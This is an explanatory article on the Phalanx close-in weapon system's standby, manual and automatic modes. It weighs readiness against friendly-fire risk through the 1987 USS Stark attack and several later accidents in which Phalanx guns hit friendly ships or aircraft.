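# When Warships Switch Close-In Guns to Automatic: Readiness against the Risk of Hitting Friends

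## What changes when a close-in gun is switched to automatic?

A close-in weapon system (CIWS) is a short-range shipboard defense with its own sensors, meant to stop missiles that have passed all the ship's other defenses. Some types launch small missiles and others are guns. The most common is Phalanx, a US-made, radar-directed 20 mm gun. About 900 Phalanx systems were in 22 navies by early 2007, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons. The crew can leave the gun in standby, set it to manual so that a person fires it, or set it to automatic so that it fires by itself at any target that meets its criteria. Captains have had reasons to avoid automatic even in dangerous waters.

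The weapon goes back to 21 October 1967, when Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-designed Styx missiles. Until then, according to a technical essay on NavWeaps, fleets had built their air defenses to destroy piloted aircraft. Small, fast, low-flying missiles posed a different problem, and small countries could afford them. The US Navy pursued a short-range missile and a gun at the same time. General Dynamics built the gun by adding two radars and a computer to the Vulcan, a six-barrel rotary cannon already in service on American fighters. The Navy tested a prototype at sea in 1973 and put the first production guns on the carrier *Coral Sea* in 1980.

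Phalanx carries its own radars partly so that it will fit on almost any ship. According to Naval Gazing, a naval history blog, the Navy wanted the gun urgently, and a ship has to supply little more than clear deck space, power, cooling water and information about its course. The better reason for the radars is accuracy. One radar searches the sky around the ship. The other tracks both the target and the gun's bullets, and the computer measures how far the bullets are passing from the target and corrects the aim while the gun is still firing. Engineers call this closed-loop spotting, and a gun that relied on the ship's general search radar could not do it.

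### How an engagement runs

When the search radar detects an object in the air, the computer starts a track. According to the essay on NavWeaps, the software then applies three tests. It discards anything moving away from the ship. It calculates from heading and speed whether the object could still maneuver to hit the ship. It also ignores anything slower than a minimum speed or faster than a maximum, and the operator can adjust both limits. If a track passes, the software gives it a priority, the tracking radar locks on and, once the target is in range, the gun can fire. Firing stops when the target disappears from radar, or when its speed and direction change abruptly as the airframe breaks up. The software then moves to the next target. It can handle up to six at a time.

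The time between first detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it is under a minute, according to *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (Mellen, 2000), a US Navy training course for the sailors who run and maintain these systems. Unofficial accounts differ on the ranges. In the NavWeaps essay, the system detects the missile at 10 nautical miles and fires its first rounds at about 2 miles, or some 4,000 yards. In Naval Gazing's account, it detects the missile at around 6,000 yards and fires its first rounds at 2,000. A missile at Mach 0.9, the speed Mellen gives for the subsonic kind, covers about 300 meters a second, so it flies 10 nautical miles in about a minute, 4,000 yards in about twelve seconds and 2,000 yards in about six.

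The gun cannot use all of those last seconds, because a missile that breaks up too close still sprays the ship with debris and burning fuel. According to Naval Gazing, the original specification set a keep-out distance of 230 yards. The gun therefore has between five and eleven seconds of useful fire against a subsonic missile, and less than half of that against one at Mach 2. These are rough figures calculated from unofficial ranges, but only the order of magnitude matters for the choice of mode.

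### Standby, manual and automatic

In standby the gun has power but cannot engage until someone changes its mode. Mellen names only automatic and manual as the primary modes and does not describe what the radars do in standby. People outside the Navy easily confuse standby with manual, since the gun will not fire by itself in either. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's inquiry into the 1987 missile attack on the frigate USS *Stark*, released by the U.S. Navy (2018), distinguished between them. It recorded that nobody had brought the gun into "AAW Manual" (anti-air warfare manual) and that the gun was in standby throughout the attack.

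A close-in gun in manual is still active and should at least warn its operator that it is tracking something. An unnamed official said in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* that in manual the gun would not have fired, "but it should have provided alarms."

Against aircraft and missiles, the system searches, tracks and evaluates threats in manual mode, as it does in automatic. In Mellen's description, the system identifies a target as a threat and displays a "recommend fire" indication, and the operator then fires the gun. The word "manual" is slightly misleading because the operator only decides whether to fire and does not aim by hand.

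That act takes time, though, when there is least to spare. Suppose the recommendation appears just as the missile comes into range, and the operator needs three seconds to notice it, believe it and fire. The three seconds are an assumption, as Mellen gives no figure. At the ranges above, the delay uses up between a quarter and a little over half of the useful firing time against a subsonic missile. The early guns fired 3,000 rounds a minute, so they would fire about 150 fewer rounds. An operator who is watching closely and expecting an attack might be faster, but one who has to ask an officer for permission will take much longer.

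In automatic mode, nobody has to approve each shot. Mellen writes that the computer program carries out every step on its own, from searching for targets to identifying the threat, engaging it and assessing the kill. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, a US Navy article, explains that the system was designed this way because its responses have to be faster than human reactions. The crew must still turn the gun on, select automatic, fill the magazine and feed ammunition up to the gun beforehand. After that, the gun starts firing when a track has passed the software's tests and come into range. Naval Gazing puts the system's reaction time to a new target at about three seconds.

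A sailor who selects automatic therefore approves every engagement that follows, against targets nobody has seen yet, until somebody changes the mode or the ammunition runs out. The first version, Block 0, held about 990 rounds, enough for twenty seconds of continuous fire. Naval Gazing estimates that this was enough for about five targets. Two men then needed 10 to 30 minutes to reload, according to NavWeaps, so firing at the wrong target may leave little ammunition for a real threat.

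The operator keeps a veto in automatic. Mellen describes a manual override that lets the operator disengage a target, and the command to stop or prevent an engagement is called "hold fire". Writers on autonomous weapons call this arrangement supervised autonomy, in which the machine selects and engages targets while a person watches and can intervene. Switching from manual to automatic changes what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is distracted, unsure or out of the room, a gun in manual will not fire at a friendly aircraft or a missile, while a gun in automatic will fire at both if both pass the tests. The override helps only if the operator recognizes the mistake before the gun opens fire, or at least before the rounds arrive.

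### The watch team

The gun has two control panels. Technicians use the local control panel, close to the mount, for operational checks. The remote control panel is in the combat information center (CIC), the room where the crew gathers sensor data and controls the weapons. In a fight, the operator at the remote panel normally controls the gun.

On *Stark*, the gun operator was an enlisted fire control technician who also had to operate a fire-control radar. The weapons control officer is above the gun operator, has a separate console in the CIC, and can order weapons assigned to targets. Smaller ships may combine jobs, and the U.S. Navy inquiry found one ensign standing watch as both weapons control officer and the officer in charge of the CIC watch.

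Both answer to the tactical action officer (TAO), the watch officer who fights the ship on the captain's behalf. The captain, or commanding officer (CO), designates the TAO in writing and remains responsible for defending the ship and for every weapon it fires. In 1987, the rules of engagement (ROE), the orders on when and how a ship may use force, explicitly gave commanders of US ships in the Persian Gulf both the right and the responsibility to take all possible measures to protect their units. But a captain has to sleep and has business on the bridge and elsewhere, so at any given moment the most senior person who can see the radar picture may well be the TAO.

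Mellen describes the team in an imaginary engagement. At two in the morning, the ship is 300 nautical miles off a hostile country and the captain is not in the CIC. An alarm alerts the TAO that the ship's receivers have picked up a foreign radar. The TAO notifies the captain and follows the contact for several minutes as more sensors provide information about it. Then the aircraft's radar changes from searching to tracking a single target, a sign that a missile launch is imminent. The TAO concludes that the rules of engagement now permit fire, picks a long-range missile, and authorizes its release, and the aircraft falls into the sea before it can launch anything.

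In that story, people have minutes to think, and they can tell what is coming from a change in the enemy's radar. Phalanx is for cases in which the enemy has already fired and the long-range defenses have missed or never engaged. The TAO won't have time to repeat the same process then, so he or she has to decide how far to trust the gun before a target appears.

### Readiness conditions and warning states

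Two other settings govern how alert a ship is, but they don't determine what the gun will do. A readiness condition is a standard level of manning. In Condition III, for example, about a third of the crew is at battle stations while the others rest or do other work. A warning state is a color showing how likely an attack is: white for unlikely, yellow for probable, red for imminent or under way. In Mellen's story, the battle group commander has set yellow before the first alarm, and the air defense commander sets red after the TAO reports hostile intent.

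Sailors often combine the two, as in "Condition III Yellow", and members of one crew can disagree about which combination is in force. On *Stark*, the TAO and the weapons control officer believed the ship was in Condition III White, while the captain believed it was in Condition III Yellow. Neither phrase determines the mode of the close-in gun. A ship may have a third of its crew at their stations, expect an attack, and still have Phalanx in standby. A separate standing order, the weapon posture, sets how close to firing the crew keeps each weapon.

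### What the gun does not check

The software's three tests concern an aircraft's motion and geometry, not who owns it. To recognize friendly aircraft, warships and military aircraft use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a cooperating friendly aircraft answers with a code. The essay on NavWeaps states that Phalanx does not recognize an IFF reply, and Naval Gazing reports that the gun does not use IFF data, but neither is an official source. Mellen, who is closer to one, doesn't address the question directly, but he lists an IFF subsystem among the parts of another ship-defense radar, the Mark 23, and mentions none in his account of Phalanx. An omission in a training course is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the other two sources, and it seems safe to accept their claim for the gun operating on its own. Ships that connect Phalanx to a wider combat system can compare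 radar tracks with IFF replies elsewhere on board.

By these rules, a friendly jet that flies low and fast toward the ship looks like a target. A slower aircraft should be too slow to count as one, but Naval Gazing notes that a helicopter's moving blades could make it seem to the early radar to approach much faster than it was. The current version, Block 1B, has an infrared camera, and *Last line of defense*, from the manufacturer RTX, advertises that operators can visually identify targets before engagement. This is an improvement when operators have time to look at the picture, but they may have none when a missile is a few seconds away.

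The captain therefore risks firing on a friend if the gun is in automatic, and firing too late to save the ship if it is not.

*Stark*'s captain, Glenn Brindel, said in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that he normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile.

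## Why did USS Stark's Phalanx not fire in 1987?

Brindel gave that explanation in Bahrain on 20 May 1987, three days after an Iraqi jet hit his frigate with two missiles and killed 37 of his crew. The Navy's inquiry found that the gun was not in manual that night. His explanation would account for a gun left in manual, so it can explain only part of what happened.

Three teams investigated the attack. Rear Admiral David Rogers led a delegation to Baghdad to find out how the Iraqi pilot had come to fire. Staff of the House Armed Services Committee spent about three days in Bahrain. Sharp conducted the most thorough inquiry, holding formal hearings beside the damaged ship from 26 May to 5 June. He could question the officers, who had declined on their lawyers' advice to make statements to the House staff. However, the U.S. Navy has released most of the chronology in his report but blacked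 out many findings on sensors and weapons and almost all of his opinions.

### What the crew expected

Iraq and Iran were at war, and both attacked merchant ships in the Gulf. In the May 1988 issue of the U.S. Naval Institute's *Proceedings*, Michael Vlahos counts 330 Iraqi missions against shipping in the nine months before the attack on Stark, which hit 40 ships. Iraqi pilots had fired more than 100 Exocets, French-made missiles that skim the sea at about 600 miles an hour, and had never hit an American warship. Washington regarded Iraq as close to an ally. Iraqi jets flew over US ships every day, and operators aboard the American AWACS radar aircraft watching the Gulf classed them as "strike support general", not hostile.

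*Stark*'s officers had received warnings. According to the U.S. Navy inquiry, staff of the Middle East Force, the American command in the Gulf, told them in February that a deliberate attack on a U.S. warship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. On 14 May the command reported that the Iraqis had flown a "ship attack profile", the flight pattern of a jet looking for a ship to hit, over the central Gulf, and that it expected more in the next two weeks. Brindel attended a briefing on these flights on 16 May. Iraqi jets flew two more of these profiles on the morning of 17 May.

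The rules of engagement set out several steps for a captain to take before firing at such a jet. The ship was to ask an unidentified, potentially hostile aircraft for its identity and intentions, and to keep asking until the pilot gave a satisfactory answer. If he kept closing without giving one, the ship was to warn him. If radio calls failed, the crew had to attract his attention another way. The rules also contained the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

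Brindel described the rules more narrowly, saying at a news conference covered by the Los Angeles Times that they counted Iraqi aircraft as friendly and let him fire only at aircraft that showed hostile intent. A lieutenant commander, replying to Vlahos in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Comment and Discussion* (1988), thought this standard hard to apply in the Gulf, where Iraqi pilots fired at unidentified radar contacts and ignored radio calls. The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued supplementary guidance after the attack, which he took as a tacit admission of this difficulty. Sharp disagreed, and in a passage that Vlahos quotes, he judged the rules sufficient for *Stark* to warn the jet and, if the pilot ignored the warning, to defend herself without taking the first hit.

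The lieutenant commander's reasonable point about shooting down a piloted aircraft on suspicion applies poorly to Phalanx, because nobody has to guess the pilot's intentions once a missile is on its way. The released rules also contained no instruction for captains to keep the gun out of manual.

### The last hour

At about 2000 local time, an AWACS crew warned *Stark* that an Iraqi Mirage F-1 was flying south over the Gulf, roughly 200 nautical miles away. Brindel stopped in the CIC at 2015 and told Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the TAO, to watch it closely. At 2024 the ship began a full-power engine test on a northwesterly course of 300 degrees.

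At about 2050 the sailor who operated Phalanx left the CIC to go to the toilet. The senior fire control technician had given him permission, but neither of them told Moncrief. The operator had not come back when the missiles hit.

At 2055 Brindel, by then on the bridge, asked why the jet was not showing on *Stark*'s radar when another American ship was reporting its position. An operator in the CIC switched the air-search radar to its 80-mile setting, and the jet appeared at 2058, 70 miles out. Brindel had just gone to his cabin, and nobody told him about the contact. The chronology that follows is Sharp's, with a few details from Vlahos. All times are approximate.

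- 2102: A radar operator told Moncrief that the jet would pass within four nautical miles. The jet's radar locked on to *Stark* for several seconds.
- 2103: With the jet 43 miles away, the operator asked permission to radio a standard warning. Moncrief replied, "No, wait."
- 2104: The executive officer, Lieutenant Commander Raymond Gajan, came in on administrative business, saw that Moncrief was busy and waited near the chart table. The fire control technician sent a seaman to find the missing gun operator.
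- 2105: The jet turned toward *Stark* at 32.5 miles. Nobody in the CIC noticed.
- 2107: The pilot fired his first Exocet from 22.5 miles. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon and reported it, and the watch at first took it for a surface contact. Moncrief now noticed the turn. He ordered a radio warning and had an ensign call the captain, who answered neither in his cabin nor on the bridge. Moncrief then sent the ensign to the weapons control console. Gajan was sitting at it, and the ensign had to ask him to get up.
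- 2108: The pilot fired his second Exocet. *Stark* radioed him twice, giving a range of 12 miles and not using the wording that the rules required. A sailor went up on deck to arm the launchers for chaff, which is metallic material that confuses a missile's radar.
- 2109: The lookout called "missile inbound" over a telephone circuit. The words reached the bridge and a sailor in the CIC, but not Moncrief. The technician locked a fire-control radar on to the jet, now about 10 miles away. The first missile hit the port side, and the second hit 20 to 30 seconds later.

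*Stark* fired no weapons and launched no chaff. The first missile's warhead failed to explode, and the second's went off about three feet inside the hull. Unburned fuel from both missiles set fire to the crew's sleeping quarters.

The pilot apparently never saw his target. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Claims Stark Violated War Zone, Pentagon Says* reported that his superiors told the Rogers team he had relied on radar alone. They said he believed the ship was inside a zone Iran had closed to foreign shipping, and so was Iranian or helping Iran. American tracking data put *Stark* 10 to 15 miles outside the zone.

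By Sharp's chronology, the crew had about four minutes to respond after the jet turned and about two after the first launch. Early public accounts gave them much less time. Officials at first put the launch at 11 or 12 miles, and a Los Angeles Times column (1987) defended Brindel by arguing that he would have had only about 60 seconds to respond. Rogers' findings may explain part of the confusion. The pilot fired his missiles 70 seconds apart, but they struck 25 seconds apart, so he must have been several miles closer when he fired the second.

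### Three accounts of the gun's mode

Brindel told reporters that the crew normally kept Phalanx in manual and was switching it to automatic when the first missile exploded. Sharp found that the gun was in standby throughout. Vlahos, who worked from the public versions of the Navy and House reports, writes that it was "turned off" on patrol and that the crew put it in standby at about 2108, a minute or so before the first hit.

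Sharp's version is the most credible. He took testimony from the people in the ship's command center and cites two exhibits for this finding. Brindel told the reporters he was there during the raid, but Sharp established that he was in his cabin from shortly before 2100 until the first missile hit, so his account of a last-second switch to automatic was secondhand at best. The man who should have been at the gun's panel was also out of the room.

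In the first week, officials who believed Brindel's statement that the gun was in manual could not understand why it had sounded no alarm, and they began to suspect a malfunction. The missing alarm is less surprising if the gun was in standby. This is only weak evidence for standby, though, because Vlahos believes that Phalanx searches for targets even in that mode. If so, a fault or an obstructed view could also explain why no alarm sounded.

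Vlahos gives no source for his claim that the gun had been off. Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012), which reprints newspaper reports from 1987 and 1988, says a Navy spokesman suggested in the first days after the attack that the ship's weapons were most likely turned off. But he was speaking before the investigation and about the weapons in general. Whether Phalanx was off or in standby makes little practical difference, since it cannot fire in either state.

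Brindel may still have been truthful about his usual practice. He could have ordered manual as the normal setting, for the reason he gave, and the watch could have let the gun go to standby on a quiet evening. The Navy's released findings do not include which setting the crew used on earlier days.

Within the week, an industry source disputed his reason, telling the Los Angeles Times that a crew could restrict the gun in any mode to particular kinds of target, such as those flying as fast as a rocket. If so, a captain could have had automatic fire against missiles without endangering friends. Pentagon officials refused to discuss whether *Stark*'s gun was in manual because the crew could not program it to tell targets apart.

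The objection holds for ships and light aircraft, which a high minimum speed would rule out. But a fighter can easily match an Exocet's 600 miles an hour, so any minimum speed low enough to let the gun engage the missile would also let it engage the fighter. Brindel was worried about low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, and the speed setting would not have removed that worry for military jets.

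### Why nobody readied the gun

The U.S. Navy inquiry found that Moncrief gave "little or no credence" to the possibility that the Iraqi pilot would shoot, although he and his watch knew that the jet could carry Exocets with a nominal range of 38 miles. They expected it to fly past and were getting ready to collect data for the report that ships had to file after warning off an aircraft. Past encounters supported that expectation. According to the Los Angeles Times column, Iraqi and Iranian pilots had often locked their radars on to American ships before, and every one of them had veered off when warned. But Moncrief held back the warning until the first missile was in the air.

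The TAO's superiors did not correct him. Gajan had written authority to direct the TAO in an emergency and could relieve him, but he spent about five minutes in the CIC before the hit without finding out what was happening. Brindel knew at about 2045 that the jet was some 120 miles away and approaching his ship on an attack profile, but went to his cabin anyway. The engine trial may have contributed. In the Los Angeles Times' *Brindel Quoted*, Brindel conceded that the crew had been less attentive than one would want in those waters, and said that the Pacific Fleet did not allow such trials in the Gulf while his own Atlantic Fleet did.

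The confusion over warning states also delayed the ship's response. Vlahos argues that the ensign had not set up the weapons console for yellow because he, like Moncrief, believed the ship was at white. He started setting it up at 2107, when a missile was already on its way. A captain who believes his ship is at yellow, as Brindel did, will also assume that the watch has readied the weapons further than it has.

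*Stark* also carried the SLQ-32, a receiver for detecting the radars of aircraft and incoming missiles. According to Vlahos, its operator had switched off the audible missile alarm because it went off too easily and distracted him from other signals. Neither of the two operators saw a missile warning on the screen, and Vlahos leaves open whether the receiver failed to identify the Exocets or the operator missed them. Either way, Moncrief did not know that missiles were coming, so he had no pressing reason to think about the close-in gun.

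Most of these failures came from the assumption that Iraqi jets would not attack Americans. Nobody who expected an attack would have let the gun operator leave without a replacement, left the weapons console empty or waited at the chart table. That assumption explains why the gun was in standby better than any calculation about the merits of automatic mode does.

### Would automatic have saved the ship?

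An unnamed source familiar with the equipment told the Los Angeles Times that the Phalanx would have worked "if they had flipped the switch to automatic," but would not say that the gun was fully functional in every mode. The U.S. Naval Institute's *U.S. Navy* (1987) said more generally that *Stark*'s weapons and electronics should have been able to detect and intercept Exocet-type missiles.

Sharp's answer is only partly public, and any opinion he gave on Phalanx alone is still secret. The Navy released a censored version of his report in October 1987, and newspapers quoted a few of the opinions that are blacked out in the file now available. One of them, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, is that the combat system could have prevented even the first hit if the crew had used it properly. He was referring to the whole system, which included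 long-range missiles, a 76 mm gun and chaff as well as Phalanx.

There are three reasons to doubt that automatic mode alone would have been enough, and the most serious is the direction of the attack. The missiles came from due west while *Stark* was heading 300 degrees, so they approached from 30 degrees to the left of the bow. Vlahos places this near the limit of the arc in which Phalanx could engage, and thinks the missiles may have come in along the edge of its blind zone. A right turn of about 60 degrees would have put them directly to port, but the ship held its course from the moment radar detected the jet until the second missile hit. Vlahos therefore thinks Phalanx might have stopped both missiles only if the gun had been in automatic and the ship had turned.

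The gun's condition is another reason. It had intermittently failed one of its operability tests, and the inquiry later traced the fault to a badly connected wire in the circuit that measures the gun's elevation. An error in elevation is serious against a missile that flies just above the water. Brindel knew about the problem but filed no formal report, because his combat systems officer had told him that the gun worked in "battle short", a setting that bypasses protective cut-outs to keep equipment running, and because the part they thought defective was on order. The crew had last fired the gun on 22 March, eight weeks before the attack, although the maintenance schedule called for a calibration firing every month. They wrongly believed they could do so only in a designated gunnery area. Sharp's released findings do not establish that the fault would have stopped the gun from hitting an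 Exocet, and Vlahos found no evidence that the gun was out of action.

Finally, even a working Phalanx might not have detected the missiles. Unnamed officials in the Los Angeles Times' *Frigate Reportedly Failed Exocet Test* described a recent exercise near Puerto Rico in which a frigate of *Stark*'s class repeatedly failed to defend itself completely against drones imitating the Exocet. One official said that the frigate's other radars tracked the drones and only the Phalanx radar missed them. Vlahos gives a milder account of what were probably the same trials, on 14 May. He writes that the Navy rated the defenses "adequate" and that the ships sometimes lost track of the incoming missile. The claim about Phalanx rests on one anonymous source. If it is correct, automatic mode would not have helped in such a case, because the gun cannot fire at a missile that its radar has not detected.

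The House committee seems about right in concluding, as quoted by Time, that *Stark* could not have ruled out a hit but could have made one less likely. With the gun in automatic and the ship on the course she held, the gun's chances of stopping a missile were poor or at best unknown. They would have been much better if the ship had turned when the jet did, at 2105, and there was probably time to do so. Stopping even one missile could have saved lives. Sharp found that each missile carried about 300 pounds of burning propellant into the ship, and that the one that failed to explode did more damage because it spread its fuel further inside.

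### What USS Coontz did

The destroyer USS *Coontz* had met an Iraqi Mirage shortly before the attack on *Stark*. Vlahos dates the encounter to three days before, while the Los Angeles Times' *Stark Skipper May Be Court-Martialed*, citing the House report, dates it to several weeks before. When the jet came within 39 miles, the crew of *Coontz* asked the pilot to identify himself. While they waited for an answer, they turned the ship broadside so that its weapons could aim at the jet, put a missile on the launcher rail and armed the chaff launcher. The pilot never turned toward the ship.

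Moncrief refused permission for a radio call when the jet approaching *Stark* was 43 miles away, and made the first call when it was at 12 miles. *Coontz* served in the same waters under the same command, so *Stark*'s circumstances did not force her to be passive. *Coontz*'s actions did not endanger friendly forces, because a ship can turn, make a radio call and load a launcher without risking a shot at the wrong aircraft. Vlahos does not mention a close-in gun among *Coontz*'s preparations, so the episode is not evidence for automatic mode. *Coontz* also faced an easier case than *Stark*, because the Iraqi pilot flew on and nobody had to decide whether to shoot.

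### The penalties

The Navy relieved Brindel, Moncrief and Gajan of their posts in June. Sharp recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief, and the Navy charged both with dereliction of duty over the ship's readiness. In July Admiral Frank Kelso, commander of the Atlantic Fleet, handled their cases at an admiral's mast, which is a disciplinary hearing rather than a trial. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, both men accepted responsibility in writing and received letters of reprimand. Brindel retired at the lower rank of commander, which would cost him about $100,000 in pension over his expected lifetime, and Moncrief resigned without a pension. Gajan received a milder letter of admonition from another admiral and could stay in the Navy.

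Kelso said he did not order a trial because the attack was unexpected and came from a source the Navy had not thought likely to be hostile, because the two officers had shown heroism in saving the ship afterward, and because a long trial would have added to the families' grief. The charge concerned readiness, and no public account of the case describes the Navy punishing anyone for choosing manual over automatic.

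### How much did fear of hitting friends matter?

Brindel's explanations changed over time. In November 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, he acknowledged "deficiencies in the watch" in a published letter but mainly blamed radars and electronics that had not worked as advertised. In a July 1988 interview, which Time reprints in summary, he described an earlier near miss. The cruiser USS *Vincennes* had just shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Brindel said that an American warship had come close to shooting down an Iranian 747 full of pilgrims, in 1985 as he recalled, and that senior officials had repeatedly reminded every captain in the Gulf of the episode and urged extreme restraint. Navy officials could not immediately confirm it.

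These explanations are compatible, but they concern different dangers. The airliner story is about harm to civilians and a captain's decision to fire on an unknown aircraft. Brindel's May 1987 remarks are about a gun hitting friendly forces because it fires without human approval. Only this second danger bears directly on the choice of mode, and it is a good reason to prefer manual to automatic.

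The risk of hitting friends is a poor reason to prefer standby to manual. Manual already leaves the shot to an operator, so standby adds almost no protection for friends, and it removes the "recommend fire" indication that could have alerted the watch. A captain who worried about hitting friends and took the missile threat seriously would have kept the gun in manual with an alert operator at the panel. The danger to friends was also small on 17 May. Sharp's released chronology mentions no friendly aircraft within the gun's range, and the Mirage was still about 10 miles away when the first missile hit.

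The fear could have affected the crew indirectly. Vlahos suggests that the briefings, which stressed avoiding a rash attack on a friendly Iraqi aircraft, encouraged a general restraint that made the crew slower even to recognize a threat. This is plausible and would help explain why Moncrief held back the radio warning, but it is hard to test, and *Coontz*'s crew worked under the same command without becoming passive.

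Fear of hitting friends may well explain why *Stark* was not patrolling in automatic, but not why the gun was in standby with nobody at its panel. That was more likely because the officers on watch did not expect an Iraqi pilot to attack them.

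## How real is the danger that the gun hits friends?

Phalanx had been at sea for seven years when Brindel gave his reason for avoiding automatic mode, apparently with no public case of it firing on a friendly aircraft or ship. The one known death came from debris, on 10 February 1983, when the frigate USS *Antrim* was practicing against a target drone off the American East Coast. The ship's Phalanx hit the drone at close range, but the wreckage bounced off the sea into the ship, and its leftover fuel started a fire. A civilian instructor died. Public accounts omit the gun's mode.

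Brindel's fear therefore rested on how the gun works, and he had no public accident to cite. The four relevant accidents happened after he spoke, one in a war and three in live-fire exercises.

### USS Jarrett and USS Missouri

On 25 February 1991 the battleship USS *Missouri* was off Kuwait, shelling Iraqi forces, with the frigate USS *Jarrett* two or three miles off her port side. *Missouri* launched chaff against a reported missile, and *Jarrett*'s Phalanx fired a burst at the chaff. *Missouri*'s former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit his ship. Three bounced off, and one went through thin plating and a guest berth without hurting anyone. According to *Friendly-fire Incidents*, part of a U.S. Department of Defense investigation into troops' exposure to depleted uranium, the gun was in "automatic engagement mode". In that mode it could fire without an order. Public accounts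 do not name the person who ordered the gun into automatic.

Accounts differ on whether a missile was in the air when *Jarrett*'s gun hit *Missouri*. The Pentagon report places the burst during a real attack, in which the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* shot down an Iraqi Silkworm, a large anti-ship missile launched from the shore. Parken (2023), in *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, places it in a false alarm that afternoon, after *Gloucester* had left. In his account, another British destroyer saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned the other ships of a missile. Parken relies on a history blog, but his version is more detailed, and it explains why *Jarrett*'s gun did not fire during the morning attack, when the missile was out of its range.

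The Pentagon report attributes the incident to a malfunction but does not identify it. Chaff drifts at about the speed of the wind, so the software's minimum-speed test should have excluded it, which points to a fault in the gun or a badly chosen setting. Alternatively, freshly launched chaff may register on the radar as a fast target. This would worry a captain more, because the gun would have been working as designed and no repair would stop it from happening again.

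*Missouri* carried four Phalanxes of her own. Parken reports that her crew switched them from standby to automatic during the morning attack and that none fired, although the missile crossed close astern, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*. The software may have calculated that the missile would miss. On the same day, a fifth gun fired at a friendly ship's chaff.

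### USS El Paso and USS Iwo Jima

On 11 October 1989 (some later accounts say 13 October), the cargo ship USS *El Paso* fired her Phalanx at a drone in an exercise about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. Rounds or fragments struck the bridge of the amphibious assault ship USS *Iwo Jima*, killing her navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor. The Navy confirmed at the time that they had come from *El Paso*'s Phalanx. In the usual account, the gun hit the drone and then fired at it again as it fell, while *Iwo Jima* was behind it.

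In its first statements, the Navy did not say which mode the gun was in or who ordered it to fire. The gun fired again at the drone as it fell, which suggests automatic mode, because the software could still have classified the drone as a threat. In manual, an operator would have had to fire at a target that was already coming down. This is an inference from how the gun works, though, and an operator could have made that mistake.

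### The Learjet off Taiwan

The deadliest accident killed civilians. On 17 September 1994 the Taiwanese frigate *Cheng Kung* shot down a Learjet that a contractor was flying to tow a target for the ship's Phalanx, killing all four people on board. The crew was supposed to open fire only after the jet had flown past the ship, but the gun fired 3.9 seconds too early. At its planned speed of 250 knots, the jet would have covered about 500 meters in that time.

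Accounts conflict on whether the gun was in automatic mode. According to one, the captain had ordered automatic mode because he feared the crew would otherwise fire too late. But the Control Yuan, the watchdog branch of Taiwan's government, censured the military in 1995 partly because the crew had disregarded the gun's automatic functions and used manual control. Both could be true if the crew had set the gun to fire by itself and then chosen by hand when to release it, but this is a guess.

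The gun fired just after the weapons officer engaged it too early. The ship's controller had told the jet's crew to prepare for when they would be overhead, and they answered "OK, ready." The weapons officer thought this meant they had already passed. Several checks could have caught his mistake. The captain had not posted the lookout who was supposed to confirm the jet's position, the TAO had been given other work, and the weapons officer had told the crew to report only the target's track, not the jet's. Nobody was using the remote panel in the CIC, so the captain could not use its disengage button to exercise the operator's veto, which is supposed to make automatic mode acceptable.

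### JDS Yūgiri and the A-6E

On 4 June 1996, about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii, the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American A-6E attack jet during RIMPAC, a large multinational naval exercise. *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* (Newdick, 2021) reports that the jet was towing a target past the ship at 700 feet and 340 knots in clear weather. Both aviators ejected, and *Yūgiri*'s crew picked them up within minutes. The pilot, William Royster, needed surgery for cuts to his face. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that he told his wife they had survived because the rounds hit the center of the plane and not the cockpit.

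A Japanese navy official at first suspected a mechanical problem, and the two countries stopped the ships from using live ammunition, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). Aviation Week's *Friendly-Fire Probe Continues* reported that Japan's naval chief later ruled out a mechanical problem and blamed the crew. The Japanese Defense Agency reported in October that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before anyone contacted the jet to confirm its position, and that the captain had failed to notice the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996).

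The officer's order is therefore well established, but the gun's mode is less certain. National Security Journal's *The U.S. Navy’s Last Line of Defense Is an Autonomous Gun* says that the gun was in manual. It cites no document, and it also says that *Yūgiri*'s gun locked on to friendly chaff, which looks like a confusion with *Jarrett*. Manual is still probably right, because it fits an order to fire best. But the order could also have released a gun that then fired on its own, as may have happened on *Cheng Kung*.

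The length of the tow cable affects how bad the mistake was. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the jet, but a Japanese defense official put it at only 100 yards, according to The Seattle Times' *Japanese Navy Shoots Down U.S. Military Jet By Mistake* (1996). At 340 knots, a target on the longer cable would have followed the jet by about 25 seconds, which gave an officer plenty of time to let the jet go by. On the shorter cable, the gap would have been about half a second, with almost no safe moment to fire. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, which relies on unofficial sources, gives an even longer distance, 5.5 to 6 kilometers. The longer cable is much more plausible, since aircraft normally tow targets up to three miles behind them.

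### How automatic mode changes the danger

The gun can harm friends in three ways. It can fire at the wrong object, fire at the right object with a friend behind it, or break up a target whose debris hits a friend.

Automatic mode most increases the danger Brindel described, firing at the wrong object, because no operator has to approve the shot. How much manual mode protects against this depends on what information the operator has that the gun lacks. An operator who has the aircraft's IFF reply or has just spoken to its pilot can catch the error, but one who sees only a track and a "recommend fire" indication has little reason to doubt it. *Yūgiri*'s gunnery officer ordered fire too early even though the weather was good, there was no enemy, and the friendly jet was flying a planned pass.

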